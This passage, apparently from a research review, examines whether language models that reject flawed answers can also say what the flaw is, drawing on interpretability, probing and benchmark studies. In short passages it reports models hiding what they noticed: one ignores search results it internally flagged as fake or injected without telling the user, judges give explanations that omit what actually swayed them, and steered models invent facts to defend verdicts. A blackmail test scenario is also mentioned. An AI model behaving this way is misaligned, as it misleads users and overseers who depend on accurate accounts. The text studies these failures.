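Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern might make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. If the pattern makes the word more likely on average, the model can probably say the word when it is relevant.

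To test whether these patterns affect what a model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

Other parts of the activation could still matter just as much, so the researchers split the activation typical of a concept into a part made up of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. But when they swapped it for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder had this effect only 5 per cent of the time, and never when they prevented the new remainder from recreating the lens patterns in later layers.

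An introspection test gave a similar result. The researchers told the model they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens pattern for a word such as "lightning", the model named the right word in most trials. When they added only the remainder, it rarely did. These experiments suggest that the model's reports draw on a fairly small part of its activations, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

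### What lies outside the reportable part

About 25 lens patterns are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues examined the rest with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. Most of the features outside the J-space concerned syntax and other bookkeeping. One responded to the variable in a program's countdown loop, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. Few critiques would need such details, but a flaw can depend on them, such as when a countdown loop stops one step too early.

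Some information stays outside the J-space until the model is asked for it. When the model continued a text with lines of a certain width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no character count appeared among the top-ranked lens words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the count appeared and the model answered "46". They then replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model now answered "65", but it still broke its lines in the same place when it continued the text.

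The model therefore used the width without reporting it, but could report it when asked. Unreported information could explain a verdict-critique gap only if the model still couldn't report it when asked for a critique. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work by Bogdan and Lindsey that comes closer to this. In that work, a model may store facts about a person in two formats, one for the person currently under discussion and one for people mentioned earlier, but it can answer explicit questions only from the first.

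Two other experiments on the J-space come closer to comparing verdicts with critiques. In the first, the researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the passage switched languages. It answered yes, even after they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In the second, they asked what language a Spanish passage was in, and the same replacement made the model answer French. So the model could still detect an anomaly after a change that made it misname a passage's language. But the researchers didn't ask it to explain the anomaly, and they used only eight passages.

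In the other experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it became worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and answering trivia questions.

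If flaws work the same way, a model without these patterns would still reach many of the same verdicts but could no longer write good critiques. The grammar task already involves judging one kind of flaw. However, most of the tasks where performance fell required the model to recall something or write a longer text, so they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to what it can report.

### How much the lens misses

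The model may still be able to report a concept that the lens doesn't show, because the lens has one pattern per token and many words consist of several. For example, when Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extended version that can show whole words, but its vocabulary has to be chosen in advance.

Anthropic published several outside responses to the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning. But they doubt that the lens captures all of them or that they form a single system. They also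 point out that the patterns may have unusually wide effects partly because the method selects patterns with large effects on what the model says.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is persuaded by the main claim but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. His team repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. They reproduced several of the results, some only weakly, but not those on arithmetic and poetry. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to the weaker model or to mistakes by his team.

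His team also found that ambiguous sentences often activated patterns for Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar concepts, but that the lens can't show them because no single English token expresses them. So a concept may seem unreportable only because of how the vocabulary divides words into tokens.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the lens can miss. The researchers had two open models find their way through simple mazes, interrupted their reasoning at various points and made them name their next move, which the models could do every time. The researchers also used the lens to predict the move, by taking the direction it ranked highest. These predictions were right only 27 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 25 per cent for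 guessing. For GPT-OSS-20B, a simple probe was right 80 per cent of the time at the points where the lens gave direction words the most weight, so the lens helped to locate the information even though it could hardly decode it.

In the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the limits of the J-space with people's limited insight into their own minds. They mention experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs, are given the other by sleight of hand, and often explain why they preferred it. They also cite earlier Anthropic research, which found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

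But a critique only has to name a real flaw, not explain how the model reached its verdict. A model could reject a proof for reasons it can't report, then reread the proof and find the faulty line in another way. A model's poor explanations of its own verdicts are therefore weaker evidence for this account of the verdict-critique gap than they may seem.

### Evidence from flawed code and false search results

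None of these studies compared a model's verdicts with its critiques of the same flawed answers. The nearest evidence is a few examples where the lens showed that a model had noticed a problem. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, "ERROR" appears in the J-space when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. That amounts to a verdict rather than a critique, since the word doesn't identify the bug.

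Gurnee and colleagues learned more from an experimental version of the lens that produces short phrases. They used it as Haiku 4.5 read a function that deleted entries from a dictionary while looping over it, which makes the program fail. The phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and part of the resulting error message, which together are nearly a complete critique. The model evidently had the words it needed to describe this bug. But this is a single published example of a familiar bug, so we can infer little from it about subtler flaws.

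A model may also have the words but not use them. In one test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" as the model read the results, but the model ignored them in its reply without mentioning that anything was wrong with them.

To test the explanation directly, researchers could start with flawed answers that a model rejects for the wrong reason, and pair each with a corrected version to rule out proxy cues. They could then check whether words for the real flaw appear in the J-space when the model gives its verdict and when it writes its critique. If they do, the model had the words but didn't use them. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because the lens can miss things a model can say.

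## Does the gap depend on how the model is asked?

A model might have the knowledge and vocabulary to write a valid critique and still not write one, because the prompt does not call for it or because information is lost in the last step from computation to text. If this rival explanation is right, a better question or a better way of reading the output should shrink the verdict-critique gap without teaching the model anything new.

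This explanation is more promising for ordinary chatbots than for the 2022 models. People mostly ask chatbots for answers and seldom for criticism. Saunders and colleagues had trained the 2022 models on thousands of critiques, so those models had plenty of practice with requests for criticism.

### From activations to words

Recognition of a flaw can show up in four places, which follow one another as the model computes its reply:

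1. the internal activations, where a probe may be able to tell flawed answers from good ones;
2. the logit margin between "yes" and "no";
3. the stated verdict, meaning the word that the model actually writes;
4. the critique.

When a model answers in one word, the activations determine the margin and the margin determines the word, so each step can lose information but cannot add any. Suppose the margin in favour of "yes, flawed" is 3.1 for a flawed answer and 2.4 for a good one. The margins distinguish the two answers, but both are above zero, so the model writes "yes" each time and the stated verdict is useless. When the model writes a critique, however, it computes new activations for every token and may work out something it had not worked out when it began.

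### A small model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues measured the first three of these places on the same task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with one made invalid by a single edit, usually by reversing its meaning. "Yes" was therefore correct in half of the 1,200 trials, but the model answered "yes" in all of them.

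The researchers then looked for the missing verdict:

1. They trained a probe on activations from 29 proof structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. Its AUC was 0.96, which means that if one picks a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the probe scores the valid one higher 96 per cent of the time.
2. They ranked the conclusions by the logit margin, which needs no training. The AUC was 0.89.
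3. They checked where the margins lay. All 1,200 were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, which is why the model never wrote "no".
4. They moved the threshold from zero to a higher value, again chosen on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

The new threshold was a margin of about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if "yes" gets at least 95 per cent of the probability that the model divides between "yes" and "no".

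No other threshold would have been much more accurate. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins follow a bell curve, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, 0.86 standard deviations from each. About 19.5 per cent of each set would then fall on the wrong side, giving an accuracy of 80.5 per cent, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured.

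Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82 per cent, while the order of the margins stayed largely the same. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90 per cent, which is more than any threshold on the original margins could give. Reasoning apparently added something that the model had not yet computed.

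Other failures came from the form of the answer. A 4-billion-parameter model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round when the options were ordered so that it had to write "A" for an unsupported conclusion and "B" for a supported one. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of 1,200 replies.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's stated verdicts may be no better than chance:

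| Regime | Does the margin separate good from bad? | Does a probe? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | A different threshold, or a prompt that shifts it |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Access to the model's activations |
| Absent | No | No | Neither of these |

The small model's trouble with logic was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment, since the probe did somewhat better than the margin. The researchers also had the model follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge a statement about where the ant ended up. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance, so the model had hardly any verdict to elicit. On shorter paths, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

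They built the grid task because a probe can succeed by using surface features. In the logic task, a probe scored 0.82 even when the model had not seen the premises, because many of the edited conclusions were implausible in themselves. This shortcut did not work when the edit only swapped two words, such as "application" and "module". For swaps that changed who did what, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the model had done some checking against the premises.

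The warning matters even more for a model's own answers. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, a simple classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, scored 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for the probe. That model's bad answers were often fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 2022 gap. Saunders and colleagues compared the flaw scores of two answers, and adding the same amount to both margins does not change which answer scores higher. The critiques did not depend on a threshold either, because the prompt always made the model criticise the answer. If anything, a misplaced threshold can hide a gap, because it makes a model's written verdicts look worse than its margins.

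### Does a decodable signal count as recognition?

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe what looks like a much larger failure to point out errors. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier step was already answered. In some versions that answer was wrong, for example by one or by a factor of ten. A probe distinguished the problems with wrong answers from those with correct ones with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. Yet none of the models without a reasoning mode expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies.

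The same probe could not predict which corrupted problems would lead the model to a wrong final answer it would otherwise have avoided. Its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, and guessing gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models register the error but that this does not affect their output or behaviour.

The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, the probe reached about 0.91 at the embedding layer, which only records which tokens are present. The model has not yet compared tokens with one another at that layer, so the probe must have been using the words and numbers themselves. In the researchers' favour, probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUC above 0.91, so they had not simply learned a separate signature for each type.

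The second half is hard to test with these models. They solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, and a model can notice a wrong number without being able to finish the calculation. The researchers' formula also counts problems that the model got wrong even with a correct context as non-failures. Regenerating the wrong number was more informative. It cut the share of problems that the probe flagged from at least 96 per cent to between 32 and 39 per cent, but accuracy did not improve to match, so the signal probably did not cause the wrong answers.

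A probe's success is weak evidence that the model recognised a flaw, because a powerful enough classifier could find the flaw from the text alone. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims: that a probe can decode a signal from the activations, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the model used this particular signal to reach its verdict. The paper's experiments support the first two but not the third.

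Researchers tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels only 46 per cent of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of presentation, while a probe on the same judges reached 85 per cent. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80 per cent. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when they shuffled the labels.

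This looks like concealment, since a general preference for "yes" makes no difference when a judge chooses between two answers. But the probe, unlike the judges, was trained on human labels from the same set of questions, so part of its advantage may come from fitting the labellers' preferences. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, which is closer to asking whether an answer is flawed, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores.

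A signal should count as recognition only if it can affect the model's output. The logit margin can, because the model's choice of word depends on it. A probe may detect a signal that has no effect on the output. If so, a model that doesn't mention the flaw has not failed to report something it recognised.

### Questions with a flaw that nobody mentions

A simpler test of the rival explanation is to ask the same model in different ways. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, did this with FaultyScience, a collection of science questions that students had submitted because they contained mistakes. The flaw is in the question rather than in an answer. For the 1,000 test questions, two annotators had each agreed that the question made no sense or had no answer as written. The table shows how often four models recognised this:

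| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, or to say what prevents an answer | Asked whether the question has an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, there are 543 club cards from several packs, Jake holds 561 of them, and he returns 111. When asked to answer it, GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and replied "93". When asked whether the question had an issue, it correctly objected that Jake holds more clubs than there are. It also wrongly objected that a standard pack contains only 13 clubs, which isn't a problem because the cards come from several packs.

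The researchers examined 646 cases where GPT-4 recognised the flaw only when asked, to find out why it had not pointed it out earlier. In about 35 per cent, it had gone straight to the arithmetic. In about 25 per cent, it had answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. In both groups, the model failed to check the question rather than to put the flaw into words.

The last column has a serious weakness, because all 1,000 questions were faulty. Without sound questions for comparison, we cannot tell how much of Qwen's 95.0 per cent is recognition and how much is a readiness to report a flaw when told there may be one.

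Some of the improvement is probably real, though. We can measure how well a model separates faulty questions from sound ones by subtracting the percentage of sound questions it flags from the percentage of faulty questions it flags. When Qwen is simply asked to answer, it can score at most 10.8 points, even if it never flags a sound question. When it is asked about issues, it scores 95.0 minus the percentage of sound questions it flags. Asking about issues therefore separates the two kinds of question better, unless it leads Qwen to flag more than 84.2 per cent of sound questions.

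A rate that high would be unusual but not impossible. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a small test with 15 correct database queries, in which a DeepSeek-R1 model flagged 47 per cent as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33 per cent and o3-mini none. Vague standards increase the rate of false alarms. In *MARQ* (2026), a study of engineering requirements, one model typically flagged 83 per cent of the sound requirements when judging whether they were "necessary", and all of them when judging whether they were "appropriate".

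Unprompted objections seem to be far more trustworthy. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. One request in each pair rested on a false premise and the other was sound. Without being asked for criticism, the models objected to 49 per cent of the flawed requests and only 0.55 per cent of the sound ones.

The wording of a question and the text around it can also shift a judge's threshold for reporting an error without changing its ability to detect one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), detailed records of how the work was done made model overseers reject 21 percentage points more of the correct work, with hardly any change in how well they detected errors. When they caught an error, they named the right one 98 per cent of the time, although the evidence was always in front of them. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*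 (2026) found that models became more lenient after seeing an earlier round of checking and repair. In three models, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points and detection by at most 1.6.

Ahn and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers and diagnoses of faulty questions. When asked to answer faulty questions, the model then recognised 67.8 per cent of them as faulty, up from 10.8 per cent. It can have learned little new science from its own writing, so this supports the view that it already had the knowledge. However, the training questions were all faulty, which could teach a model to object too readily. A related model, trained on GPT-4's replies, diagnosed flaws in about 13 per cent of sound questions about causes instead of answering them, though it did this for none of the sound questions in a harder science test.

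When Tsui added "But" instead of "Wait" after a planted error, average accuracy on school mathematics more than tripled, to 61 per cent. Here too, the model had to continue to a correct answer, not state what was wrong. Together, these experiments make a good case that how a model is asked decides whether it looks for a flaw. They provide much less evidence about whether a model that has found something wrong can then say what it is.

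### Writing the reasons before the verdict

Many current judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This could shrink the verdict-critique gap, because a verdict that follows from a flaw the model has just described should seldom be right for the wrong reason. The model can also consider several possible flaws and drop those that turn out to be mistaken. The gap could even reverse if a model described a real flaw and then gave the wrong verdict, as models did in Yang and Wang's work on impossible engineering problems.

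The gap can also shrink because the verdicts get worse. A model that would judge correctly without written reasoning may reach the wrong verdict if it first writes a poor critique. We therefore need to know whether written reasoning improves verdicts.

For mathematics and code, the gap usually depends on how the model is asked. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model choose the better of two replies with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 77 to 96 per cent on mathematics and code, and from 60 to 79 per cent on difficult chat questions. On easy chat questions, where it was already right 95 per cent of the time, reasoning added one percentage point.

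Researchers have also compared trained verifiers that write reasons with verifiers that only give a score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model on 8,000 step labels. The resulting verifier found errors in mathematical solutions better than score-only verifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of verifier and tested them on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The most reliable kind wrote out its reasoning, then gave one verdict on the whole solution. A verifier that wrote a verdict on every step and stopped at the first mistake did poorly. Lee and colleagues explain that its errors add up over long solutions, and that it rejects solutions in which a mistake is later corrected. So written reasoning helped, but having to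 find a faulty step made the final verdict worse.

Written explanations do not always help, even in mathematics. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two verifiers from the same base model on the same solutions. One marked each step "correct" or "incorrect", while the other wrote an explanation before each mark. The verifier without explanations was slightly better at finding the first error, with an F1 score of 67.5 against 65.7. The base model had no special training in reasoning, which may be why the explanations did not help.

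Score-only models also remain competitive on broader tests. On RM-Bench, *Think Twice* (2025) reports 85.9 for a reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and 70.9 for a score-only model with 70 billion. However, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a newer score-only model with 8 billion parameters at 82.6. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning in such comparisons may come from better training data. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that score-only models mostly led on long texts, except on mathematical reasoning, where judges that write did better.

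More accurate verdicts do not by themselves close the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected many of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' study without giving the right reasons.

### Tasks where reasoning makes the verdict worse

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning on three sets of paired replies. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. On questions about safety and general knowledge, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers read individual cases and found that reasoning could hurt by introducing irrelevant considerations.

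On safety questions, clear criteria may help a model more than reasoning does. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from 84 to 88 per cent, while a written list of criteria without reasoning raised it to 95.

Stronger judges seem to gain less from reasoning before they give a verdict. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers text, images, video and sound, found that writing a critique first helped weaker models but did little for stronger ones and sometimes slightly harmed them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges were consistent rather than correct. Most became less consistent without reasoning, but on hard comparisons some of the best, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or became more so.

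The largest reported drop is probably misleading. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, switching on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode cut its accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9 to 1.2 per cent. Its accuracy on clean problems also fell by more than half. Its replies to the corrupted problems averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so it may not have finished its reasoning. In addition, the model had to solve the problems rather than judge them.

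Some of these losses could occur because the model judges by an overall impression that it cannot put into words. If it has to argue first, it may rely on a poor argument instead of a good impression. Mistral Small 4 did worse on grammar when it reasoned, which fits this explanation, but GPT-5.5 improved on the same test. Irrelevant considerations introduced by the reasoning would explain a drop just as well.

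### Do the written reasons produce the verdict?

A verdict that follows written reasons may not depend on them, because the model may have settled on the verdict first and then written reasons to match. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a probe could often read a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other answer, the model often changed its answer, and it sometimes invented facts in its reasoning to support the new one.

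Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found one direction in a Qwen model's activations that tracked both what the model approved of and what it accepted as true. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's verdicts on simple facts, and its stated reasons changed to match. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their biological relationship when pushed towards "yes".

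In these experiments, the verdict and the reasons had a common cause inside the model. The experiments show that this can happen under artificial pressure, but not how often it happens in normal use. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested conditions closer to normal use. It added irrelevant labels to the replies being judged, such as a date of 2025 or 1950, or a note that a human or a language model had written the reply. The labels shifted the judge models' choices, but the models' written explanations never mentioned the labels.

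On the other hand, written reasons raised accuracy from 77 to 96 per cent for Jayarao and colleagues' judge on mathematics and code, and took Villuri and colleagues' small model past the best accuracy that its original margins allowed. Reasons that only justified a verdict already reached could not have produced these gains. The written steps probably help a model reach its verdict in tasks that require working something out, though they may not help where it can judge immediately.

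This also limits what the logit margin can reveal about a judge that reasons first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that by the time such a judge reaches the verdict, its prose has already committed it, so the probability of the verdict word mostly repeats that commitment. Lee and colleagues get round this by having the verifier write several separate pieces of reasoning and averaging the results:

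score = (1/*M*) × [P(Yes | reasoning 1) + … + P(Yes | reasoning *M*)].

If seven of ten pieces of reasoning end with a 99 per cent probability of "yes" and three end with 1 per cent, the average score is about 0.70, even though each verdict looks almost certain. A fair test of the verdict-critique gap in a reasoning model would need this kind of average, because the margin from a single piece mainly reflects which line of argument the model happened to write.

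## What does each explanation predict about larger models?

A better prompt can make a model point out flaws it would otherwise not mention. Developers can also build a larger model, but the explanations for the verdict-critique gap lead to different predictions about how much that would help.

If models score lower on critiques than on verdicts only because critiques are harder to produce, the gap should close as models approach perfect scores on a fixed task. Suppose a critique takes five decisions, each as hard as the verdict. A model that gets each decision right 70 per cent of the time will write a valid critique 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), a gap of 53 points. At 90 per cent per decision the gap is 31 points, and at 99 per cent it is 4. On a harder task, where accuracy per decision is lower, the gap should reopen. The prediction is definite, but it is a weak test of the explanation,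 because two scores that both approach 100 per cent must converge whatever caused the gap.

The other explanations lead to different predictions:

- If critiques are too rare in training text, more text of the same mix should help, but slowly. Say each tenfold increase in text removes a fifth of a model's invalid critiques. A model whose critiques are invalid half the time would need a hundred times as much text to get down to 32 per cent. This prediction is not very firm. Larger models may learn more from each example, and Davidson and colleagues' work on invented facts suggests that an ability can appear once a model has read enough.
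- If localisation is the obstacle, the gap should grow with the length of the text, in small and large models alike. The prediction is fairly firm about length but says little about size.
- If judgements rest on features that have no words, the gap may stay the same or widen, because a larger model can pick up subtler cues. But larger models may also describe things better, as GPT-4 did when it stated rules that GPT-3 could not. This explanation is compatible with almost any trend, so its prediction is the least firm.
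- If the prompt or the output step is at fault, size need not help, and a small model with the right prompt should do about as well as a large one. This is fairly easy to test.

### Larger models make flaws that are harder to find

Researchers often ask a model to criticise its own answers. This test is harder for a larger model, because its answers are better and their remaining flaws are less obvious. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15 per cent of the weakest models' summaries, but in over 30 per cent of the best models'. Among the summaries that labellers did criticise, those by larger models were also harder for a model to criticise. A model could therefore become a much better critic and still find the same share of the flaws in its own answers.

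The best-of-two test from 2022 can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *a*, and its two answers to a question are independent. The pair then contains one right and one wrong answer with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and only in those pairs does the choice matter. If verdicts pick the right answer ten percentage points more often than critiques in such pairs, the gap in overall accuracy is

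0.1 × 2*a*(1 − *a*).

The measured gap is 5 points when the model answers half the questions correctly and 1.8 points when it answers 90 per cent correctly. It would shrink by almost two-thirds even though neither verdicts nor critiques had improved.

A fair test gives every model the same answers to judge. But if an old or weak model wrote those answers, they may contain only flaws that are easy for newer models.

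### The 2022 scaling results

Saunders and colleagues ranked their five pretrained models by "scale" using loss after fine-tuning, which measures how badly a model predicts what the labellers wrote. They used loss rather than the number of parameters because the models had learned from different text. Among directly comparable models, lower loss correlated closely with more parameters. But the labellers' text included critiques, so some of the improvement in critiques with "scale" may be built into the measure.

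Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. OpenAI concluded that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. Larger models, unlike small ones, could also use their critiques to improve their summaries. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, although the researchers thought this made little difference.

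For summaries, the gap between verdicts and critiques stayed about constant as models got larger. Both methods of choosing between two summaries may have improved slightly. When models chose among more than two summaries, the benefit of choosing by verdict seemed to grow slightly with scale, while the benefit of choosing by critique did not. If anything, the gap may widen with scale, but the critique results were noisy.

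On most of the synthetic tasks, the gap may have decreased with scale. For 3-SAT, where the gap was positive, a decrease means that critiques were catching up with verdicts. For addition and alphabetising, where it was already negative, a decrease would mean that critiques were getting further ahead of verdicts with the help of the outside checker. On the RACE reading questions, the gap rose, probably because verdicts were catching up with critiques that were already close to perfect.

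Saunders and colleagues expected the outside checker's advantage to fade in very large models, because such models should learn to predict which critiques a human would accept. Among the tasks with negative gaps, only RACE fits this expectation. It is hard to conclude much from these results, because there were only five models and each had trained on its own wrong answers to the synthetic tasks. The best-of-two calculation also shows that the gaps could have shrunk just because the models got more answers right.

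The gap for summaries stayed constant as models grew, so size alone seems unlikely to close it soon. This does not refute the harder-output explanation, though, because neither verdicts nor critiques were near their ceiling. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the improvement in critiques was a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would persist under reinforcement learning.

### Older and newer models on the same solutions

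Later benchmarks come closer to a fair test. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 2,999 solutions to school mathematics problems, all written by one small model. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution and explained the error. Every tested model had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. An explanation counted only if the model had also identified the right step.

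| Model | Correct solutions wrongly rejected | Flawed solutions rejected | Step also right | Step and reason also right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.7% | 93.8% | 30.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.5% | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 96.8% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.8% | 98.3% | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.4% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 32.7% |

The gap between recognising a flaw and stating it appears to shrink fast. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the faulty step and explained the error in 22 per cent of the flawed solutions it rejected. GPT-4 did so in 50 per cent and o1-preview in 68 per cent.

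But GPT-3.5 rejected nearly everything. To correct for this, we can subtract each model's false alarm rate from its correct rejection rate, which leaves 10 points for GPT-3.5, 61 for GPT-4 and 86 for o1-preview. If we then subtract the percentage of flaws that each model explained, the gaps are −10, 15 and 20 points, so the gap appears to *grow*. The two sizes of Llama 3 show the same reversal.

This second calculation is rough because the explanations get no similar correction for luck, and its result depends on the prompt. When the prompt included three worked examples, GPT-3.5 was much less likely to reject solutions, and the same calculation gives gaps of 12, 19 and 13 points, with no clear trend. So critiques improved greatly from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, but these data do not show whether they caught up with verdicts.

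The results are more informative about where the better models failed. When GPT-4 named the right step, it gave the right reason 95 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for o1-preview and 66 per cent for GPT-3.5. When the stronger models rejected a flawed solution but did not explain the flaw, they had nearly always named the wrong step. At least for school mathematics, this supports the explanation that models have trouble locating the flaw over the explanation that they lack the words to describe it. However, the scoring is strict, because a model gets no credit if it describes the real error but places it one step too late.

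In *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 5,975 solutions in seven subjects, including medicine, logic and coding. In one experiment they took 100 flawed solutions from each subject and told the models that the solutions were wrong. Llama 3 70B then correctly named the faulty step 34.6 per cent of the time, up from 14.5, and also gave the right reason 25.7 per cent of the time, up from 9.1. GPT-4 Turbo hardly improved, going from 40.9 to 41.6 per cent for the step and from 37.9 to 38.0 for the reason.

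So Llama often failed because it had not recognised that there was an error. GPT-4 must have failed for another reason, since it still missed most of the errors when it knew they were there. If this holds for other models, the reason for failure changes as models improve, and no single explanation will fit models of every size.

### Size within a family and across families

Comparisons between generations of models don't isolate the effect of size, because newer models also have better data and new training methods. Size is also a poor guide to performance across model families. Llama 3 70B explained more flaws on MR-GSM8K than DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V2 scored higher overall on MR-Ben. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, outscored a DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion on MR-Ben. MetaMath-70B, which is specialised in mathematics, scored close to zero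 on MR-GSM8K because it kept solving the problems instead of judging the solutions.

The effect of size is clearer within a model family. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that critique accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters within series such as Gemma 3. Performance was poor below about 30 billion parameters. But this does not show that the gap between recognising and stating flaws narrows in larger models, since their verdicts may improve just as much as their critiques.

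This also leaves the prediction about scarce critiques untested. To test it, researchers would need to train models of one size on increasing amounts of text with the same share of critiques, then compare the models' verdicts and critiques on the same set of answers. Comparing older and newer generations of models would not test it, because developers change the mix of training text as well as the amount.

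### Near the ceiling on formal proofs

The best newer comparison comes from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards on the same 200 formal proofs. Each proof rewrites an expression step by step, citing the equations that justify each step. A program generated the proofs and planted one error in each of 97 of them, either by changing part of an expression or by citing the wrong equation. The models had to say whether each proof was correct and justify their answer. For a flawed proof, they had to name the first wrong step and say what should have been there.

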